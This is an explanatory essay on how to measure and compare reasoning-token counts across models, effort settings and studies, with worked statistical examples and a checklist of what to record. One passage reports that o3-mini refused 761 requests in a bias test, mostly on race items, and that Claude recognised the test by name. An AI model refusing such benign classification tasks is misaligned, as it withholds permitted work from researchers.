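*OckBench* looked at how token use changes as problems approach the limit of what models can do. Its 200 problems cover maths, coding and science, and it measures a problem's difficulty by the share of models that solve it. Across nine OpenAI models and effort settings, token use generally rose as the pass rate fell. On the problems that models hardly ever solved, however, the counts varied widely and were often very large. There was no typical length for giving up. (The counts include the visible answer.)

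Some of that variation arises because *OckBench* kept the problems on which models differed most in token use, so the spread should be smaller on an ordinary set of problems. The finding is still plausible, because a very hard problem can get a short trace if the model settles on a wrong answer early, or a very long one if it never settles on an answer.

The relation between token count and difficulty also differs between companies. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini wrote more as the problems got harder. Gemini 3 Pro wrote around 20,000 tokens on nearly all of them, then jumped to its output limit on the hardest few. Ranking problems by token count therefore works reasonably well with the GPT models, but reveals very little with Gemini over most of the benchmark. It is worth checking a model's counts against problems of known difficulty before using them this way.

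The type of task matters too. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, tested reasoning models on invented Italian words. In one experiment, people and models saw a real word and chose which of two invented words seemed closer to it in meaning. For example, they chose between "enfi" and "mavinchi" for "alcolismo" (alcoholism). The other experiment reversed this, with one invented word and two real ones. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 Italian speakers.

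The researchers counted the reasoning tokens used by o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, averaged the counts over three runs, and compared them with human response times. Two models, two experiments and two prompt versions gave eight correlations. Only one was statistically significant, at 0.28 for o4-mini in the first experiment. If there were no relation, eight independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

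Chen and colleagues also compared the token counts with how much people disagreed about each item. In the second experiment, o4-mini used more reasoning tokens on items that people disagreed about more, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.29 for the two prompts. DeepSeek-R1's counts had no significant relation to either measure. With only fifty items, the experiment could have missed a weak relation, but it would almost certainly have detected one as strong as the 0.57 correlation in the original study.

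People make these choices by intuition, from the sound and spelling of the words, and can't deduce a correct answer. The tokenizer also splits an invented word into fragments that may not match the parts an Italian reader would notice. Written reasoning can hardly help with this task, so it isn't surprising that the amount of it doesn't track difficulty. The result still limits how widely the original finding applies, because that finding rests on DeepSeek-R1.

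### A hidden count in a test of bias

Researchers may want to measure difficulty that comes from a model's own associations. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure automatic associations in people. People taking the test sort words and faces into categories as fast as they can. They are usually slower when the category pairings go against a common association, such as when they must press the same key for insects and pleasant words.

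Lee and Lai replaced the response time with a reasoning token count. Each request worked as follows:

1. The prompt listed the words for two groups and two categories, such as men's and women's names and words for career and family.
2. It gave a rule. In the compatible condition, the rule followed the stereotype (men with career, women with family). In the incompatible condition, it reversed it.
3. It named one word, such as "Steve", and asked the model to pick the category according to the rule.

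The researchers repeated this for every word in ten such tests, with 20 wordings of the question, making 12,920 requests to each closed model. The paper states that OpenAI's o3-mini ran at its default effort, medium.

In nine of the ten tests, o3-mini used significantly more reasoning tokens when the rule went against the association. The average increase was 53%. The exception was a test that paired mental and physical diseases with "temporary" and "permanent". o3-mini's counts come in steps of 64 tokens, which is coarse for traces this short (the paper's example has 64 tokens in one condition and 192 in the other), but rounding is very unlikely to produce a consistent difference over thousands of requests.

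OpenAI doesn't release o3-mini's traces, so Lee and Lai repeated the tests on four models whose reasoning they could read:

| Model | Significantly more tokens against the association | Significantly more tokens with it | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (trace hidden) | 9 tests | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 7 | 0 |

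Three of the four models gave the same general result as o3-mini, so the effect is unlikely to come from how OpenAI counts tokens. The effect varied in size and was noticeably smaller for DeepSeek-R1.

In all the tests on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more when the rule followed the stereotype. Its traces partly explain this. Most of them mentioned bias, and Claude often recognised the test by name. But it named the test far more often when the rule went against the stereotype, and its traces on race were shorter in that condition. Lee and Lai conclude that the content of the traces doesn't readily explain the differences in length. If the cause is unclear from the full text, it can't be determined from a token count alone.

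At medium effort and with these prompts, o3-mini wrote more hidden text when the rule reversed a common association. It also did more computation, since the comparison is between short, nearly identical prompts to one model. Lee and Lai go further and suggest that the model "struggles more" with information that contradicts what it has learned. That is one possible reason for the extra text, but the model may also have checked an odd-looking instruction twice or considered whether it should answer at all.

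O3-mini's refusals suggest that safety training may have raised some of its token counts. The model refused 761 requests, nearly all of them about race, and 85% of its refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype. Refusals used far more tokens than answers, so Lee and Lai rightly excluded them from the main analysis. But the model may have considered refusing other requests before complying, and those traces are still in the data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared with flowers and insects, where the model had little reason to refuse. On the race and gender tests, the token count could combine an effect of association with an effect of safety training, and researchers could separate the two only by reading the reasoning text.

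It is also unclear how the 53% difference would change at another effort level. At low effort, a model might skip reasoning on such a simple question in both conditions, and the difference would disappear even though the model's associations had not changed.

Another experiment shows that the effort setting can affect reasoning cost far more than the condition being tested. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested whether models respond to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as preselecting an option. At the same effort level, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cost about three times as much with the preselected option as without it. With the nudge present throughout, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. If a study accidentally ran its two conditions at different effort levels, a difference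 that large would obscure even a threefold effect of the nudge.

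## How to compare token counts from different experiments

Here is an invented example. Two research groups test whether adding an irrelevant sentence to a logic puzzle makes a model reason for longer. Neither group sets an effort level. Study A uses a model whose default is medium, and study B uses its successor, whose default is high. Their mean reasoning token counts are:

| | Plain puzzle | With irrelevant sentence | Difference | Ratio |
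|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A (older model, medium) | 420 | 500 | 80 | 1.19 |
| Study B (successor, high) | 1,150 | 1,270 | 120 | 1.10 |

The effect of the sentence grew by half when measured in tokens but shrank from 19% to 10% when measured as a proportion. Both calculations are correct, so the claim that "the effect grew" is ambiguous unless the researcher names the scale.

Whether to compare differences or ratios depends on how the new model and setting would change the counts if the extra sentence had the same effect. If they added 730 tokens to every puzzle, study B should have found 1,230 tokens with the extra sentence. If they multiplied every count by 1,150/420 ≈ 2.74, it should have found about 1,369. The actual figure, 1,270, falls between the two predictions.

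The difference between two token counts matters to someone who pays for the tokens. For a question about reasoning, the ratio is probably the better starting point, because Sun and colleagues found that effort behaved more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget that adapts to the task. The multiplier is only rough, so it is safest to report both the difference and the ratio.

### Separating the model from the setting

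Studies A and B differ in both model and effort level, so neither scale shows which one changed the result. Two more sets of runs would help: the older model at high effort and the successor at medium. Suppose they gave these results (also invented):

| | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 420 and 500 (ratio 1.19) | 1,050 and 1,250 (ratio 1.19) |
| Successor | 460 and 506 (ratio 1.10) | 1,150 and 1,270 (ratio 1.10) |

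High effort multiplies the token counts by 2.5 on both models but doesn't change the ratios. The smaller ratio is therefore due to the change of model, since the irrelevant sentence affects the successor less at both effort levels. If the older model's ratio had been 1.10 at high effort, the effort setting would have been the better explanation.

The groups should do all these runs in the same period and in random order. If the provider has retired the older model, running the successor at medium is still useful because it shows how much the setting alone changes the counts.

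### Which comparisons are strongest

The table ranks four kinds of comparison from strongest to weakest.

| What the researcher compares | What a difference in token counts supports |
|---|---|
| Two conditions with the same model, setting and period | The condition changed how much the model wrote |
| Two settings of the same model | The setting changed how much the model wrote, perhaps along with its tool use |
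| Two models at the same named level | People who choose that level get more reasoning tokens from one model |
| Two models at their defaults | People who choose no level get more reasoning tokens from one model |

The strongest comparisons also require the prompt and the rest of the request to match. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, asked Claude Opus 5 to choose between two options in 18 dilemmas, 40 times each. At max effort with English prompts, the model reasoned on 157 of 720 calls. In another max-effort batch, with Korean prompts and adaptive reasoning explicitly turned on in the request, it reasoned on 492 of 720. Both batches would appear in a results table as "Opus 5, max". The researchers don't know which difference caused the gap.

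A model usually uses more reasoning tokens at higher effort settings. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), mean reasoning tokens never fell as a model's effort level rose. Neighbouring levels can still have almost identical counts. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between AI agents that use computers, found that Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 449 reasoning tokens per call at medium effort and 446 at high.

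Different models can use very different numbers of tokens at the same effort level. At high effort in *CLASHarness*, Claude Opus 5 averaged 47 reasoning tokens per call, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 446. In the basic version of *ScrambleToolBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed similarly at high effort, but Claude used 4.6 times as many output tokens per solved task. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer, warns against directly comparing counts from different providers because their tokenizers and reporting differ. However, tokenizer differences alone could hardly explain the nearly tenfold gap in *CLASHarness*.

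Comparing models at their defaults adds the provider's choice of level to all of these differences.

### Paired puzzles and repeated calls

Models reason far more on some items than on others. At max effort, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned on 32 of 40 calls for one of Won and colleagues' dilemmas and on none of the calls for nine others. Study A should therefore use the same puzzles in both conditions and calculate the difference in reasoning tokens for each puzzle.

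Suppose study A has 100 puzzles per condition, and token counts vary between puzzles with a standard deviation of 300. If each condition used different puzzles, the standard error of the 80-token difference would be √(300²/100 + 300²/100) ≈ 42. The 95% interval would run from about −3 to 163, so the sentence might have had no effect. If both conditions used the same puzzles, much of the variation would cancel out, because a puzzle that takes many tokens in one condition tends to take many in the other. If the differences within each puzzle had a standard deviation of 150, the standard error would fall to 150/√100 = 15, and the interval would run from about 51 to 109.

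The claim that the effect grew needs its own test. If study B's difference has a standard error of 25, the 40-token increase from 80 to 120 has a standard error of √(15² + 25²) ≈ 29. Its 95% interval runs from −17 to 97, so chance could explain the increase.

Repeated calls improve the estimate for each puzzle but don't increase the number of puzzles. A researcher should average the token counts for each puzzle, then calculate the uncertainty across puzzles. Moon did this and decided in advance not to report a 99th percentile from fewer than 100 puzzles.

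A mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each item separately from other variation, can do both steps at once. NIST, the US standards agency, used one to analyse the accuracy of 22 language models on three benchmarks. For token counts, a simple version would be

log Cᵢⱼₖ = μ + aᵢ + βxⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ,

where Cᵢⱼₖ is the count for puzzle i in condition j on call k, μ is the overall level, aᵢ is the puzzle's own tendency to draw long reasoning, xⱼ is 1 if the puzzle has the irrelevant sentence and 0 if not, and ε is the remaining variation. The sentence multiplies a typical count by e^β.

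On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 100 to 200 tokens counts as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000. The scale also reduces the influence of the few very long responses that experiments commonly produce. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for example, Gemini 3 Flash at high effort had a median of 667 reasoning tokens and a mean of 1,046.

Averaging the logs of token counts can give a different answer from averaging the counts themselves. Suppose one puzzle goes from 100 tokens to 200 and another from 1,000 to 900. The mean count stays at 550, so the total is unchanged, but averaging the logs gives a typical ratio of √(2 × 0.9) ≈ 1.34. Both methods are valid, so a paper should state which it used.

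### Zeros and missing counts

Zeros need separate treatment, since they have no logarithm. The simplest solution is to report two numbers, the share of calls with any reasoning and the mean length of the reasoning in those calls. Multiplying them gives the overall mean. For Claude Opus 5 in *CLASHarness*, this works out as:

| Effort | Calls with reasoning | Mean tokens, all calls | Mean tokens, calls with reasoning |
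|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.7% | 5.1 | 109 |
| Medium | 11.3% | 17.6 | 156 |
| High | 23.7% | 46.5 | 196 |

The overall mean number of reasoning tokens rose about ninefold from low to high effort. Most of the increase came from the model reasoning five times as often, while the reasoning, when it occurred, was only 1.8 times as long. GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, skipped reasoning slightly more often at high effort than at low (29.0% of calls against 23.4%), so its rise from 29 tokens to 140 came entirely from longer reasoning.

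The last column of the table compares averages over different sets of calls. Calls that get reasoning only at high effort are probably easy and have short traces, which would lower the high-effort average. On a call that gets reasoning at both levels, the token count could increase by a factor of more than 1.8.

The share of calls that use no reasoning tokens also depends on the questions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort used none on 18.5% of calls in one part of the experiment (median 110 tokens) and on 62.4% in another (median 0). The paper reports medians, quartiles, means and the share of zeros for each configuration, which is good practice.

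Treating missing token counts as zeros makes a system appear to use fewer tokens than it did. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how agents perform on reasoning tasks, failed to capture token counts for some combinations of agent software and benchmark, so its token averages cover only attempts with a recorded count. When four tasks lacked records for one agent system, the researchers excluded those tasks for every system to keep the set of tasks the same.

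### Runs that hit the cap

If a run stops at a cap of 8,000 tokens, the researcher knows only that the model would have written at least that much. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they record the survival time as a minimum.

Suppose nine puzzles take 1,000 tokens each and a tenth hits the cap at 8,000. The mean is at least 1,700. Dropping the tenth puzzle would give a mean of 1,000, which is too low because it excludes the longest response. The median is 1,000 either way, and it stays reliable if well under half the runs hit the cap.

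If two studies used different token caps, a researcher can apply the lower one to both sets of counts. With caps of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, any count above 4,000 in the study with the higher cap becomes 4,000. This makes the counts comparable, although both means understate the full length of the reasoning. The same adjustment doesn't work for accuracy, because nobody knows what a closed model would have answered if the cap had stopped it earlier.

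Truncation can affect one model much more than others. In *Argo-Bench*, all 65 runs that used up the context window (the most text a model can take in at once) came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which had a shorter window than the other models. Longer reasoning at higher effort filled it sooner. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about images, raised its cap from 16,000 to 64,000 output tokens per call at max effort to avoid cutting off the reasoning. This was sensible, but a generous cap at every effort level would have avoided changing the cap and the effort at the same time.

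Looking only at the runs that are still going is also misleading. Carlon and colleagues report that just 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on GPQA Diamond were still reasoning after 8,192 tokens. Those runs mostly involve questions that the model found hard, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how much 8,192 tokens of reasoning would help on a typical question.

### When the model sets its own token count

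Researchers often group responses by length and check whether longer reasoning goes with better answers. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the model determined the length, and a question's difficulty may have affected both the length and the answer.

*Pattern over Pixels* (Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested five models on screenshots of webpages with repeated elements, such as a column of cards or a menu. One element was 10% or 20% larger or smaller than the others, and the model had to fill in its size in the page's code. The models usually answered 100%, the size of the other elements, which the researchers call pattern-completion bias. They sent each screenshot once to each model through OpenRouter in late March 2026, with a cap of 4,096 output tokens and every other setting at its default.

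Only the two OpenAI models returned reasoning token counts. ChatGPT-5.3 used no reasoning tokens on 806 of 1,440 screenshots. Its answers were biased on 93.2% of those, compared with 40.8% in the group of responses averaging about 64 reasoning tokens. Nguyen and colleagues note that they observed the token counts and did not control them, so the result is a correlation. They are less careful in their discussion, where they say that moderate reasoning halves the bias.

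An obvious difference in size could both prompt the model to reason and make the right answer easier to see. Suppose a model sees 100 obvious differences and 100 subtle ones. It gets 30% of the obvious ones wrong and 90% of the subtle ones, whether or not it reasons. If it reasons on 80 of the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones, its error rates are

- with reasoning: (80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.9) / 100 = 42%
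- without reasoning: (20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.9) / 100 = 78%

Reasoning has no effect in this invented example, yet the error rates differ by 36 points.

This could explain much of the result for the other OpenAI model, Codex-5.3. On screenshots without added visual noise, 26% of its answers were biased when the odd element was a card and 71% when it was text. Its responses with the fewest reasoning tokens were biased 78% of the time, and those with more tokens about 40% of the time. If the short responses were mostly about text and the longer ones mostly about cards, the gap would appear even if reasoning had no effect on bias.

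The explanation fits ChatGPT-5.3 less well, because its bias was almost the same for cards and text (69% and 67%). Even its worst combination of element and size change gave a rate of 80% on those screenshots, well below the 93.2% for responses without reasoning. Something else must have contributed, possibly the reasoning itself, other differences between the webpages, or whether the model happened to notice the odd element on that run.

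A better experiment would measure the effect of the effort setting by running every screenshot several times at each of several effort levels, then comparing each screenshot's results across levels. In many maths benchmarks, as described earlier, the confounding has the opposite effect and can make reasoning look harmful.

### What to hold equal between models

A comparison of different models has to hold something equal, and what to hold equal depends on the question. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, says that scoring should always be the same for every model. It says that how far to standardise the prompts and settings used to generate answers depends on the goal, because a model may need different conditions to show its best performance.

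Default effort settings are suitable for studying what ordinary users get. They are a poor choice for most other purposes because companies change them and document some of them badly.

Comparing models at the same named effort level is fairer than letting some use a higher level than others, but it doesn't equalise the amount of reasoning. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the meaning of a word in context, warns that ranking each model at its best level mixes capability with effort. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 offered xhigh, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped at high. With all three at high, they scored 95.2%, 94.2% and 94.9%, a spread of one point. Some models have no effort setting to match, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which *Argo-Bench* nevertheless lists under high.

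Equal token budgets are better for testing what a model can do with a given allowance. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave six models the same total budget on each benchmark, between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, including input, output and reasoning. They plotted success against tokens used instead of reporting a score at one budget.

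A low score may only mean that the token budget ran out, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range, especially when the results could affect safety or policy. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, added 11.9 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

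An experiment that gives each model the same token budget still needs to set an effort level. McFadyen and colleagues set effort to high for OpenAI's models and xhigh for Anthropic's, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Claude Opus 4.6 has no xhigh level, so some software presumably converted the request. The same number of tokens can also represent different amounts of text and computation, because tokenizers and the FLOPs per token differ between models.

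A buyer would naturally compare models by cost. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reported in June that Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort scored 56 on its index and cost $1.78 per task, while GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 55. Such a comparison needs a date, because a price cut changes the result even if the models write the same text.

Maximum effort is suitable for testing the most a model can do. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows each reasoning model the longest output its developer permits, and uses the provider's own token counts where they are available. But maximum effort is a bad way to equalise how much models reason. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076 reasoning tokens at the max setting, while GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 at xhigh.

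For most research on token counts, the best option is to run every model across its effort levels and plot accuracy against both tokens and cost. This costs more than a single run, but it lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the level. Where that is too expensive, the paper should at least put the level next to the model's name, as Artificial Analysis does in its headline results and the research organisation Epoch AI does in data entries such as "GPT-5.5 (xhigh)". There is no settled standard yet, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

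### When an open-weight replication helps

When a conclusion depends on what the reasoning contains, it helps to repeat the experiment on an open-weight model, where researchers can read the reasoning traces. In the invented puzzle studies, the traces could show whether the extra 80 tokens came from the model trying to use the irrelevant sentence or from it noting that the sentence was irrelevant and moving on.

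Saving the original tokens of each reasoning trace helps when a researcher needs to control the reasoning directly. Carlon and colleagues did this, which let them rebuild any part of a trace exactly. In one check, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question. Accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points for both Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, which is good evidence that the content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length.

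Repeating an experiment on an open-weight model can't show what a closed model was doing. If both models write more when the puzzle has an irrelevant sentence, the effect is less likely to come from one provider's training or token counting, as with Lee and Lai's bias tests. If only the closed model does, the two models may just differ. A replication is of little use for questions about the closed product itself, such as its cost at the default setting.

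### What to record

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that a reported score depends on everything about how the researchers ran the model, including the token budget, the stopping rules and the way they combined several answers. The same applies to token counts. A study should record:

- the model version that the API returned, as well as the name in the request (when Moon asked for "gpt-5.4-mini", the API used a version dated 17 March 2026)
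- the dates of the runs
- the route, meaning the provider's own API, a product or a gateway
- the effort level in each request, set explicitly even when it matches the default
- the mode, such as adaptive reasoning, a thinking budget or OpenAI's pro mode
- the output cap and the number of runs that hit it
- the tools and the agent software, with version numbers
- whether reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the conversation
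- the number of repeats per item, the order of the requests and the treatment of failed calls
- the raw usage record for every call

Agent software belongs on the list because it alone can greatly change token use. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran the same model with the same settings on the same 45 programming tasks in three programs. Claude Code added a fixed 17,134 input tokens to every call, and mini-SWE-agent added 1,382. The model averaged 88 steps per task in Claude Code and 55 in OpenCode. The paper also infers from the totals that Claude Code sends earlier reasoning back to the model, though this couldn't be observed directly.

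Raw usage records let other researchers redo the analysis. If the record of each call is matched to its puzzle and condition, they can calculate how many responses had no reasoning, how many hit the cap, and the typical ratio for a single puzzle with a few lines of code. They can't calculate any of these from study B's mean of 1,270 tokens.
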